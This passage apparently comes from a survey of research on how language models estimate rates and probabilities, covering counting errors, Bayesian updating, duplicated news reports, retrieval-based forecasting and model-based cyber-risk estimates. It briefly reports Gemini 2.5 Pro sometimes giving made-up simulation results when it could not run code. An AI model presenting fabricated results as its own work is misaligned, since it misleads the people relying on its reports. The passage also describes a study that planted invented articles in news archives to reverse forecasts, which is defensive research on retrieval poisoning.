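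The larger models did well when given a frequency table. On the largest table, Llama 3.3 70B named the most common combination 97% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 21% of the time. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate to 88%.

The researchers scored the probability estimates by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and correct probabilities, so 0 is perfect. No model scored worse than about 0.02 on the basic version, which only required dividing each count by the total. On the conditional version, which also required adding up the relevant counts, scores for the largest table ranged from 0.016 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.198 for Llama 3.1 8B.

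Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt listed the raw observations instead of a table of counts, so the model had to count them itself. The researchers tried this only with the two strongest models, and only for naming the most common combination, because smaller models consistently failed. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B did worse with raw lists.

| Observations | Frequency table | Raw list | Raw list, with code |
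|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 135 | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| 180 | 99% | 55% | 99% |
| 270 | 96% | 28% | 97% |

Accuracy fell as the researchers added observations, even when they kept the number of possible combinations at 12. The longer lists also had more combinations, which could have made the task harder, but this doesn't fully explain the drop. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy recovered almost completely when it could write and run a program to count, so counting was the main obstacle.

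The model could have been only slightly wrong about the frequencies and still scored 28%. In the 60-observation version, the most common combination appeared 10 times and the runners-up 8 times, so a small miscount could change the answer. The researchers didn't ask for probabilities with the raw lists, so their results can't show whether miscounting makes a model's estimates too high or too low.

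### Why a miscount is not an availability effect

If a model miscounts at random, sometimes finding 27 accidents and sometimes 33, its estimates will scatter around 3%, and averaging over many lists will remove most of the error. An availability effect pushes estimates in one direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. Accuracy scores like those above can't distinguish these two kinds of error, because they treat an answer as wrong whether it is too high or too low.

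Some counting errors push estimates in a particular direction. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) had models read lists of facts about which person was in which place and then answer questions about them. When each person or place appeared in more of the facts, the models still recognized nearly all the facts they had read, but they more often accepted false ones that paired a person from one fact with a place from another. If a model made this kind of mistake with a list of similar plants, it might count accidents that aren't in the list, and its estimate would be too high. The models also remembered less from longer lists. If a model overlooked accidents in a long list, its estimate would be too low.

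An experimenter could separate miscounting from availability by asking the model for the number of accidents and records as well as the rate. If the model correctly reports 30 accidents in 1,000 records but estimates the risk for a typical plant at 10%, miscounting doesn't explain the estimate. A second test could replace the accidents with a dull event, such as a change of letterhead, and keep everything else the same. A higher estimate for accidents than for letterhead changes would suggest that the kind of event affects the estimate, as well as the number of examples.

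Small models would need careful checks in such a test because wording affects their basic ability to handle frequencies. When Pournemat and colleagues replaced the letters with fruits, car brands, neurology terms and other labels, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped steeply for some kinds of label, while GPT-4.1-mini's barely changed.

### Coin flips

If the prompt supplies the totals, miscounting can't explain a wrong estimate. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion weights. The models saw up to 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, along with the running totals, and had to predict the next flip. The researchers took the probability a model assigned to "heads" as its estimate and compared it with the Bayesian estimate for a flat prior. After 75 heads in 100 flips,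 for example, the Bayesian estimate is 76/102, or about 74.5%.

The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%. If the same happened with a 3% accident rate, smaller models would overestimate it and larger ones would underestimate it, and neither error would come from how memorable accidents are.

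These figures may understate how accurately the larger models could estimate the coin's bias. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, heads is the best prediction for every flip, so a model that gives "heads" a probability of nearly 100% could be making that prediction instead of overestimating the rate. Pournemat and colleagues saw something similar when they asked GPT-4.1-mini for one random sample at a time. It strongly favored common outcomes, even though it could read the frequencies from a table almost perfectly. Researchers who want a model's estimate of a rate should ask for a percentage.

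How the flips were divided among messages also affected accuracy, especially for small models. The average error of Qwen 2.5 3B was 26.4 percentage points when each flip came in its own message, 15.3 when they came ten to a message, and 18.2 when all 100 came at once. The evidence was the same each time, so an analyst who pastes in records one by one may get a different estimate from one who pastes in the whole file.

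Other experiments have found that models update too little. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that every model it tested moved its probabilities less than Bayes' rule required, although larger models followed the rule more consistently. These results and those of Samanta and colleagues don't support a general claim that models overreact to examples.

### Do recent examples count for more?

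In a random sample from a stable process, the order of the records carries no information. A model that gives more weight to recent records will therefore change its estimate when someone shuffles the list.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured how example coin flips change the predictions of small open-weight models. Before seeing any flips, all the models favored heads. Telling models without instruction training how often the coin landed heads had little effect, and they kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Three example flips brought predictions considerably closer to the coin's actual probability of heads, but even 100 didn't make them match it fully.

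The researchers then showed the models 100 flips from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for the first half and 25% for the second. They described the models' predictions with a version of the beta-binomial update in which old evidence fades:

a → γa + 1 after heads, or γa after tails

b → γb + 1 after tails, or γb after heads

The estimate is a / (a + b), and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary update. When γ is 0.9, each flip counts 90% as much as the one after it. The total weight approaches 1/(1 − γ), so even a long history counts for no more than about ten flips.

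The best-fitting factors ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-trained Mistral 7B. Even the Mistral model therefore behaved as if it had only about 11 flips as evidence. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) also found factors below 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, using rolls of a loaded die and numbers drawn around an average.

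Discounting of this strength would make estimates of rare events very unstable. In a long list of records with a factor of 0.91, the latest record has about 9% of the total weight. If it showed an accident, the estimate would be at least 9% even if the true rate were 3%. After ten more records without an accident, that accident would still contribute about 3.5 percentage points. This resembles Tversky and Kahneman's example in which seeing an overturned car makes accidents seem more likely for a while.

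But these factors probably exaggerate what would happen with the analyst's records. Both studies changed the odds halfway through the sequence, and a sensible forecaster discounts old evidence after noticing such a change. Neither study fitted a factor to a process that stayed the same throughout. The models were also small and are now old.

Models may also get worse at updating their beliefs during long interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested models in games where they had to infer an opponent's strategy from its moves. The models' updates were approximately Bayesian at first but got worse as the games went on.

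### What reasoning changes

Newer models can do much better, but they often need to reason before they answer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented classes of protein and experiments for telling them apart. The prompt gave the starting probability of each of eight classes, the probabilities behind each experimental result, and the results so far. The model then had to estimate the probability of each class. The names and numbers were new, so a model couldn't have learned the answers in training.

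Without reasoning, all five open-weight models gave probabilities far from the correct ones after seeing the results of only a few experiments. Three of the models, two from the Gemma 4 family and one from Qwen 3.6, were released in 2026. With reasoning switched on, those three gave almost exact answers however many results they had seen. They set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

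A harder version required a computer simulation because no formula gave the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified this but couldn't run code, and it sometimes gave made-up simulation results. When it could run Python, its answers were close to correct. This result and GPT-4.1-mini's recovery on the long lists are good evidence that running code can remove much of the error when the problem is calculation.

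Filbry and colleagues also found that a model's probabilities can contradict each other when they come from separate conversations. For example, a model might give an event a lower probability than a narrower event included in it. They checked 30 sets of forecasting questions, and for most models and types of contradiction, more than half of the sets produced one. When the questions came in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers contradicted each other in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B's in only one. Tests for availability usually ask for the two estimates in separate conversations so that the first can't influence the second. Some of the difference between the estimates will therefore be ordinary inconsistency, which only repeated runs can average out.

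### Copies of one report

An estimate can also rise because the same evidence appears several times. Such repetition is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet.

They then tested how copies affect models' judgments, using 80 false claims about invented people. Because the people were invented, the models could judge the claims only from the reports in the prompt. Each report came from a different invented outlet, and the model had to answer true or false. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims. The last column shows the results when a note explained that all the copies were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

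| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 reworded reports | 3 copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Three copies of a report greatly increased how often Llama and phi4 accepted claims. The increases for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash already accepted nearly everything after one report. Among these experiments, this is the clearest sign that the number of examples itself has an effect, since the extra copies added little or no evidence. But Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Part of phi4's drop came from answers that ran past the length limit without giving a verdict.

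Both the number of copies and the number of outlets mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording. It accepted every claim when the three reports told the same story in different words, but 36% when a note identified them as rewrites of one story. Even with the note, phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost all the claims.

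The note apparently led Gemini 2.5 Pro to discount the story itself as well as the extra copies. The model accepted a single report 64% of the time. If the copies add nothing, it should accept three copies with the note about as often, but the last column shows 0%. Rejecting them all was correct only because the claims were false. Similarly, strong models lost accuracy when Shao and colleagues told them to count each source only once.

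The percentages show how many claims a model accepted, and they may exaggerate how much its probability estimates changed. If copies raised a model's probability for every claim from 45% to 55%, its acceptance rate could jump from 0% to 100%. The puzzles that Shao and colleagues used are better for measuring the size of the error because the models had to state a probability.

Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning switched off, treated three complete copies of a report as worth about 2.9 independent reports. Starting from even odds, the copies should have raised the probability to 65%, the reliability of a single report, but a weight of 2.9 raises it to about 86%. The model also overweighted truly independent reports, treating three as worth 3.9.

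GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, erred in the opposite direction. It gave three partly overlapping reports a weight of 0.67 when the right value was 1.70, so its answers stayed too close to the starting probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned at a low effort setting, gave weights within 0.01 of the right one. They are also larger models, so we can't tell from this comparison alone whether reasoning made the difference. The pattern is consistent with the results of Filbry and colleagues, who switched reasoning on and off in the same models.

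Removing the copies works better for a model that ignores notes about sources. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a collection of 15,084 real news articles and used software to group the copies. When phi4 saw only one report from each group, it accepted 9% of the copied false claims, compared with 57% to 67% before. Its acceptance rate for true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. A detector that compared wording missed all 600 copies that three language models had reworded, so the researchers added a second one that checks whether a report names any new people, places or organizations.

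### Longer prompts with the same evidence

Adding examples also makes the prompt longer, so one condition in the experiment on copied reports checked for the effect of length by placing the three copies among seven reports about other claims. This made the prompt as long as the one with ten copies.

| Model | 3 copies alone | 3 copies and 7 unrelated reports | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71% | 40% | 44% |
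| phi4 (14B) | 90% | 93% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 99% | 85% |

Adding the unrelated reports lowered Llama's acceptance of claims about as much as adding seven more copies did, so length or distraction could explain why it accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. That doesn't explain the results for phi4, which accepted far fewer claims after ten copies but was unaffected by the unrelated reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to accept the copied claims when the copies appeared among other news. The margins of error are up to 11 percentage points, too small to account for these changes. Metales and colleagues don't explain the changes, but perhaps identical reports look less suspicious in a varied collection.

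Extra text can therefore raise or lower a model's belief in a claim, depending on the model. Padding experiments that measure only accuracy, such as Liu's, can't show this.

The 3% example could be used to separate the effect of length from the effect of number more clearly. An experimenter would add unrelated text to the list with 3 accidents in 100 records until it was as long as the list with 30 in 1,000. If the padding raised the estimate, the cause would be length or distraction. If only the list of 1,000 records raised it, the cause would be the number of accidents or a counting error, and asking the model for the counts would help to tell which.

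An example's position in the prompt may also affect the estimate. Several research groups have reported that models use information in the middle of a long text less than information at the beginning or end. Cao and colleagues looked for this pattern in lists of words, because people remember the first and last items best, but didn't find it at the lengths they tested. Remembering words is also a different task from estimating a rate. None of these studies moved the same accidents to the beginning, middle or end of a list to see whether the estimated rate changed.

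## Does retrieving more documents raise a model's probability forecasts?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the text the models read. A forecasting system instead finds its own documents with a search tool. In one study of small open models, retrieving news raised the average forecast by 6 to 16 percentage points, although the forecasts were already too high without it. Part of that rise was probably an error, because articles written to favor neither outcome also raised forecasts. But retrieval does improve forecasts on some kinds of question. Tests of larger models don't show whether their average forecast also rises.

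### How a forecasting system works

Lu and Zhang, in *The Corroboration Illusion*, built forecasting systems from two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes 3 8B. One of their questions was whether Tether, a company that issues a digital currency, would be insolvent in 2025. The basic system answers such a question in five steps:

1. The model reads the question and some background, then writes five search queries.
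2. A search tool compares the queries and the question with 17.4 million news articles and picks the 20 closest in meaning. It considers only articles from the 60 days before the forecast date.
3. The model rates the relevance of each article from 1 to 6, and the system keeps up to ten articles with a rating of at least 4.
4. The model summarizes each of these articles in up to eight bullet points.
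5. The model reads the summaries, gives at least three reasons for "no" and three for "yes", weighs them, and states a probability. It does this five times, and the system reports the median.

Taking the median of the five forecasts can't correct an error they all share. The search and the relevance filter both favor articles about the event in question, so the model reads an unrepresentative sample and has to supply the base rate itself.

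Lu and Zhang used 500 resolved questions from prediction platforms. The questions dated from after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the outcomes. Only 15% of the events happened.

### Forecasts with and without documents

The average forecast was 0.20 when the system had no documents and 0.46 when it had three to five. Lu and Zhang did not randomly assign how many documents the system had for each question, so the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. An event that is about to happen tends to attract more news, which would justify some of the gap. An empty search can also be a sign that nothing is happening, as with the complete archive that held only four accident reports.

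Running the same 500 questions with and without retrieval gives a fairer comparison. The last column of the table shows how often events that happened received higher forecasts than events that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| System | Average forecast | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no retrieval | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, retrieval | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.722 |
| Qwen, retrieval and base-rate prompt | 0.39 | 0.184 | 0.744 |
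| Hermes, no retrieval | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.719 |
| Hermes, retrieval | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.750 |

New information should change individual forecasts. But if a forecaster's probabilities are right on average to begin with, it shouldn't change their average. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of many events a 15% chance and then searches the news. If a quarter of the searches turn up alarming reports that justify 45%, finding no such reports in the other searches must justify 5%, because 0.25 × 45% + 0.75 × 5% = 15%. In general, the probabilities after a search average out to the probability before it:

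Σ P(E) × P(H | E) = P(H)

Here H is the event, and the sum runs over every possible search result E. A forecaster who starts too low should move up on average after reading good evidence. Qwen started too high, with an average forecast of 0.33 when 15% of the events happened, so good evidence should have lowered its average. Instead, the average rose to 0.49.

The Brier score has two parts, which show how much harm this rise did:

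Brier score = (average forecast − share of events that happened)² + variance of the errors

For Qwen, retrieval increased the first part from about 0.03 to about 0.12, which accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the 0.091 increase in the whole score. The second part hardly changed, and the ranking of the questions slightly improved. Retrieval would therefore have helped a little if the forecasts were used only to decide which events to look into first. But the probabilities Qwen gave with retrieval implied that about 245 of the 500 events would happen, when only about 75 did.

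None of these systems did well. A forecaster who answered 15% every time would have scored 0.127, although nobody could have known in advance to choose 15%. Prices on the prediction platforms scored 0.074, so traders had useful information that the models lacked or misused.

### Placebo documents

Real articles contain information that may justify higher forecasts on some questions. As a control, Lu and Zhang had a model write five placebo documents for each question, instructed to give equal weight to developments on both sides. When they added these to the archive, the average forecast rose by 0.036 for Qwen, 0.070 for Qwen with the base-rate prompt, and 0.029 for Hermes. The Brier score worsened in all three systems.

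Chance is an unlikely explanation. Two identical runs of Qwen differed by an average of 0.06 per question, but such differences go in both directions and should nearly cancel out over 500 questions.

A shift toward 0.50, which balanced articles could have caused by making the models less sure, can't explain the result for Hermes. Its average forecast was already 0.48, so moving every forecast to exactly 0.50 would have raised the average by only 0.02, less than the measured rise. The same argument applies to Qwen with the ordinary prompt.

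The placebos may not have been neutral, however. The one that Lu and Zhang print, about Tether, describes subpoenas from two regulators and a reserve shortfall of nearly $1 billion. A reader who believed it would have good reason to think insolvency more likely. A news story about an unlikely event is hard to write without inventing some sign that the event might happen, so many of the placebos may lean toward "yes". Human raters could have checked this by judging which way each article leaned.

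The rise after adding placebos is smaller than the 0.16 rise in Qwen's average from ordinary retrieval. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the placebos were added to real articles that the system could already find, and the first few documents may have more influence than later ones.

When all the articles supported "yes", additional articles tended to raise the forecast by smaller amounts. Lu and Zhang had a model invent such articles and varied their number. One article raised Qwen's average forecast by 0.13, five raised it by 0.22 and ten by 0.27. This pattern alone isn't evidence of an error, because someone who believed the articles should also give a higher forecast, and each new article should matter less if it mostly repeats the others. The forecasts also had limited room to rise, since a probability can't exceed 1.

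### Two attempts to lower the forecasts

The base-rate prompt in the table above contains a reminder that most questions of this kind resolve "no" and that news coverage of a possibility doesn't make it likely, plus an instruction to stay near the base rate unless reports describe concrete, confirmed developments. With this prompt, Qwen's average forecast fell from 0.49 to 0.39, and its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184.

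The prompt may not account for all of the improvement, because the same system also used a stricter relevance filter and kept at most five documents instead of ten. The prompt also contains a hint, since 85% of these questions resolved "no". On questions where half the events happen, the same hint could push forecasts too low. Even with the prompt, Qwen did worse with documents than without any (0.159).

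The prompt didn't stop placebos from raising the system's forecasts either, and the increase was about twice as large as with the ordinary prompt. This may be because, when a system keeps at most five articles, five new ones can make up most of what it reads.

Lu and Zhang also tried making a separate forecast for each document, plus one with no document, and reporting the median. Each additional document then adds one forecast to the median instead of lengthening a list of arguments. Qwen's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222. They attribute the improvement to removing the effect of having many documents. They didn't combine this method with the base-rate prompt.

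Taking the median of forecasts that each use one article can't remove an increase that every article causes on its own. If each article alone raises the forecast from 0.33 to 0.45, the median will be 0.45 whether the system has three articles or nine. The method could therefore stop forecasts from rising as articles are added and still leave them too high.

### Where news helps and where it hurts

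Larger models also do worse on some subjects when given news, and better on others. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question twice, once without news and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models.

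| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Across all subjects, accuracy barely changed, from 64% to 62%. The differences between subjects are uncertain because each subject had only 25 questions, so one question changes a model's accuracy by four percentage points. Even the large drop in entertainment amounts to three or four questions per model. The four models were also given the same news, so they may have made the same mistakes. GPT-5 didn't follow the pattern, as its accuracy rose slightly in entertainment and stayed the same in technology.

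The Brier scores from this study are hard to trust. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had fallen on the same side of 50% as its answers, each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, for an average of no more than 0.34. The prompt asked for an answer and a separate confidence figure, and high confidence in "no" may have been scored as a high probability of "yes".

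The printed examples show how news can mislead a model. One question was whether the S&P 500 stock index would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, the model correctly answered "no", reasoning that the index was near a level it would struggle to pass. It switched to "yes" after reading headlines from the previous few days about record highs. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias, because the model gave the latest headlines more weight than the longer history.

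Rumors caused a similar mistake on the question of whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. The model correctly answered "no" without news, then changed its answer after reading headlines from April and May that described such an increase as likely. The headlines discussed a possible increase, but the question required the tariffs to take effect by the deadline.

News can also wrongly lower a forecast. Another question was whether applications to MATS, an academic program, would open in March. The search returned mostly articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed a correct "yes" to "no". These examples show that several kinds of error occur, but not how common each is. Karkar and Chopra don't report average forecasts, so we can't tell from their results whether news raised the models' probabilities overall.

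*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results for plain retrieval, in tests of three older models on four sets of forecasting questions. Retrieval worsened GPT-4o-mini's average Brier score (0.269 to 0.300), hardly changed DeepSeek-V3's (0.244 to 0.249), and slightly improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's (0.254 to 0.246). All three models gave fewer correct answers with retrieval.

### When the archive contains good evidence

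Retrieval did better in *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine open models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, on 216 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models answered from memory or with a tool that searched a frozen archive of Reddit posts from before each outcome. Retrieval improved the Brier scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, with its score falling 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179.

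These results are compatible with the upward shift that Lu and Zhang measured, because about half of the events in this test happened. Ye and colleagues balanced the questions so that a model couldn't do well by always giving the same answer. Of the resolved questions in the pool they drew from, 83% had ended in "no". An upward shift does much less harm when half the events happen, and it can help. If an average forecast rose from 0.33 to 0.49 on these balanced questions, the first part of the Brier score would improve by about 0.026. The same rise worsened it by about 0.083 on the questions where 15% of the events happened.

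The choice of questions also favored retrieval. Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which the archive held strong evidence, as measured by an automated check that used the known outcome. An analyst can't run this check before an event, and a search about a chemical plant may find nothing that bears on its future.

Even here, retrieval hurt on some subjects. Ye and colleagues found that it corrected 16 more answers than it spoiled in sports and 12 more in awards, but in entertainment it spoiled 31 more than it corrected. Nearly all the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would be number one that week. Most songs never reach number one, so a model that stayed near the base rate was usually right. With retrieval, the models found excited posts from fans and treated them as evidence for "yes".

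This resembles an availability effect, since many posts discussed a song's success but contained little information about its chances. It is also consistent with the drop in entertainment that Karkar and Chopra found with different models and sources.

Giving the models access to later posts brought little extra benefit. When Ye and colleagues moved the cutoff from a quarter of the way through each market's life to the end, Qwen3-8B's accuracy with retrieval rose only from 61.0% to 63.4%. But this test varied how late the retrieved posts could be, not how many documents the model read, so it can't show how many documents are enough.

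Retrieval probably helps most when a document contains the answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. The model answered open-ended questions by naming an outcome instead of choosing "yes" or "no". It was right 86% to 94% of the time when the retrieved news mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% when the news didn't. Some of this gap may arise because the answers to easy questions are more likely to appear in the news.

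The analyst's question about a chemical plant can't be answered with a name from a news story. The closest equivalent would be a document that gives the accident rate for similar plants, but a search for accidents may not find such a document.

Sarfati and colleagues also removed retrieved articles one at a time. In 460 of 1,303 cases, this changed the model's stated probability by more than five percentage points, though some of these changes would have occurred by chance. In 107 of the 460, the model's written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. An analyst who reads only the model's explanation could therefore miss a document's influence. The researchers measured the size of these changes but not whether documents tended to raise or lower the probability.

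Reasoning about the documents made little difference to confidence. Using a larger model from the same family, Sarfati and colleagues compared normal answers with answers the model had to give immediately. Its stated confidence was nearly the same in both cases, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test. This suggests that higher reasoning effort might not undo a shift the documents have already caused, although the researchers did not test this directly.

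### Searching more than once

A system that searches repeatedly is more likely to find an unusual report. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested this with newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. For each of 308 prediction-market questions, they planted one invented article in an archive of real news and checked whether two systems found it. The simpler system searched once and read five passages. The other followed the published design of the AIA Forecaster, in which ten agents each run up to six searches and a supervisor can run three more. The single search found the article in 28% of cases, and the repeated searches found it in 92%.

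The next table breaks these results down by subject and adds a separate set of questions about stocks. A reversal is a forecast that switched from disagreeing with the planted article to agreeing with it.

| Questions | Found, one search | Found, repeated searches | Reversed, one search | Reversed, repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 23% | 88% | 16% | 22% |
| Politics | 33% | 98% | 31% | 63% |
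| Economic releases | 28% | 89% | 30% | 46% |
| Stocks | 17% | 88% | 33% | 33% |

Repeated searching found the planted article about three to five times as often as a single search did, but reversals increased much less. Each agent read about 22 passages instead of five, so the article made up a smaller share of the evidence. When Zhang and Stadie made sure both systems read the article, it reversed 74% of the opposing market forecasts in the single-search system and 53% in the repeated-search system. The stock forecasts show no overall difference, partly because many were close to zero and changed sign even when the system hadn't found the article.

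Ten agents with differently worded searches will probably find the one alarming report that a single search would miss. They will also find more of the ordinary reports that give it context, if the archive contains any. An archive of accident reports has no records of uneventful years, so searching it more can only turn up more accidents.

The 92% figure may be too high for a live system. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt the AIA Forecaster from its description and replaced its web search with archives of roughly 4,000 passages, where each article is ranked against far fewer others than on the open web. The two systems also differ in how many forecasts they make and how they combine them, so the comparison shows the effect of the whole design, not of each additional search.

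A control condition shows how newer models react to one extra genuine document. When Zhang and Stadie gave the single-search system a genuine article that it hadn't found, its forecast crossed 50% in 17% of cases, compared with 52% for an invented article in the same position. When the planted article was in the archive but the system didn't find it, only 7% of forecasts crossed 50%. Genuine news therefore has some influence, as it should, but most of the effect of the invented articles came from their claims. The study doesn't report whether the genuine articles raised or lowered forecasts on average, so it doesn't show whether extra documents shift newer models' forecasts upward.

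### Judging each document against a base rate

Fixing the base rate before the model reads any documents might stop them from pushing up its forecast. The method in *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first sets a starting probability from past data or, if there are none, from the model's general knowledge. The model then reads each piece of evidence separately and judges how strongly it supports each possible answer. A program groups items that come from the same source, keeps one from each group, and combines the judgments using Bayes' rule.

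Unlike Lu and Zhang's method, which makes one forecast per document and can repeat the same upward push in each, this method has the model judge only what a document adds. An uninformative document should therefore leave the estimate unchanged.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 60 questions with GPT-5.4-mini. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

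| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads all the evidence at once | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Same, with the starting probability supplied | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| LEAP without the starting probability | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |

The starting probability mattered most. Without it, LEAP did worse than a model that read everything at once. Grouping also helped, as we would expect if repeated reports make a system overconfident. In the full test with five models, LEAP improved the Brier score for three and slightly worsened it for two.

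These results make it plausible that LEAP reduces the upward shift, but they don't show that it does. Chen and colleagues didn't vary the number of documents or report average forecasts. More than half of their 347 questions came from tests of research and web browsing, not forecasting. Most of the 347 were also multiple-choice, so forecasts couldn't shift toward "yes". A direct test would give LEAP and an ordinary system the same yes-or-no questions, with and without placebo documents, and compare the average forecasts.

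LEAP could make the shift worse if the model misjudges the documents. On questions where each option is separately true or false, each item of evidence that strongly supports an option multiplies its odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, before other adjustments. An estimate that starts at 15% would rise to 50% after one such item, 85% after two and 97% after three. If the model mistook balanced articles for strong support, the estimate would climb quickly as more were retrieved, whereas a median of separate forecasts would not.

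The accident reports from the opening example would be a hard case. The model is given only the question and one report at a time, so it can't account for how the search selected that report. It might reasonably treat each report as a sign of danger, and grouping by source wouldn't help if the ten reports describe ten different accidents.

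## What does this mean for risk assessments made with models?

People already use language models to assess risks, but no one tested whether the assessments described below change with the number of reports the model reads. An analyst can avoid this problem by having the model label a random sample of records and then calculating the rate from the labels, as long as the records include uneventful cases. If they don't, the analyst can ask for the same estimate with different numbers of documents and report how much it changes.

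### A model as a panel of experts

In the Delphi method, a panel of experts give estimates with reasons, a facilitator shares a summary, and the experts revise their estimates over repeated rounds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this method to estimate how much AI increases the damage from cyberattacks, with both people and a language model as the experts.

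They described nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and calculated the damage from each as follows:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They divided the chance that an attack succeeds into steps, such as breaking into a network and then moving through it. They first estimated every factor without AI, using statistics and past attacks. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems.

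Nine cybersecurity experts each made 50 estimates for one kind of attack, ransomware aimed at small and medium-sized companies. The estimates covered ten factors at five levels of AI ability. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and made all the estimates again.

For the other panel, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a network defense specialist. In the prompt, they gave the model the figures for the case without AI and a series of steps to follow, from breaking down the benchmark task to checking its own uncertainty. They collected only one round of estimates because a second round had made little difference in early trials.

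The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied. If the model's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 40% too low, its total would be 78% too low even with perfect probabilities, because 0.6³ is about 0.22. The experts' and the model's estimates of how much AI raises the total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

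Both panels started from the same figures, which also makes their close match on probabilities less impressive. For example, the chance of deploying the ransomware was already 80% without AI. Anyone who expected AI to help had to answer between 80% and 100%, so a fixed answer of 90% would have been within 10 percentage points of theirs.

The human experts' risk estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, but the model's did not. According to the prompt, the AI system could solve every task up to and including the one described, so a harder task should never have lowered an estimate, but for some factors it did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have reacted to how relevant the described task was to the step of the attack it was estimating. If so, the estimate depended too much on the example in the prompt and too little on what the example implied about the system's abilities,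 which would resemble an availability effect. But they also suggest that their difficulty ranking may be wrong, or that the experts' estimates rose steadily because the experts saw all the tasks together.

### What agreement with experts proves

Experts and models may agree because they have learned from the same prominent cases. Attackers rarely publicize their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the data behind their figures without AI. Their historical examples include the LockBit ransomware group and the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. LockBit also came up in the experts' workshop, and Claude's training text very probably covers both. If unreported failures lead both experts and models to overestimate how often attacks succeed, their estimates will agree and all be too high.

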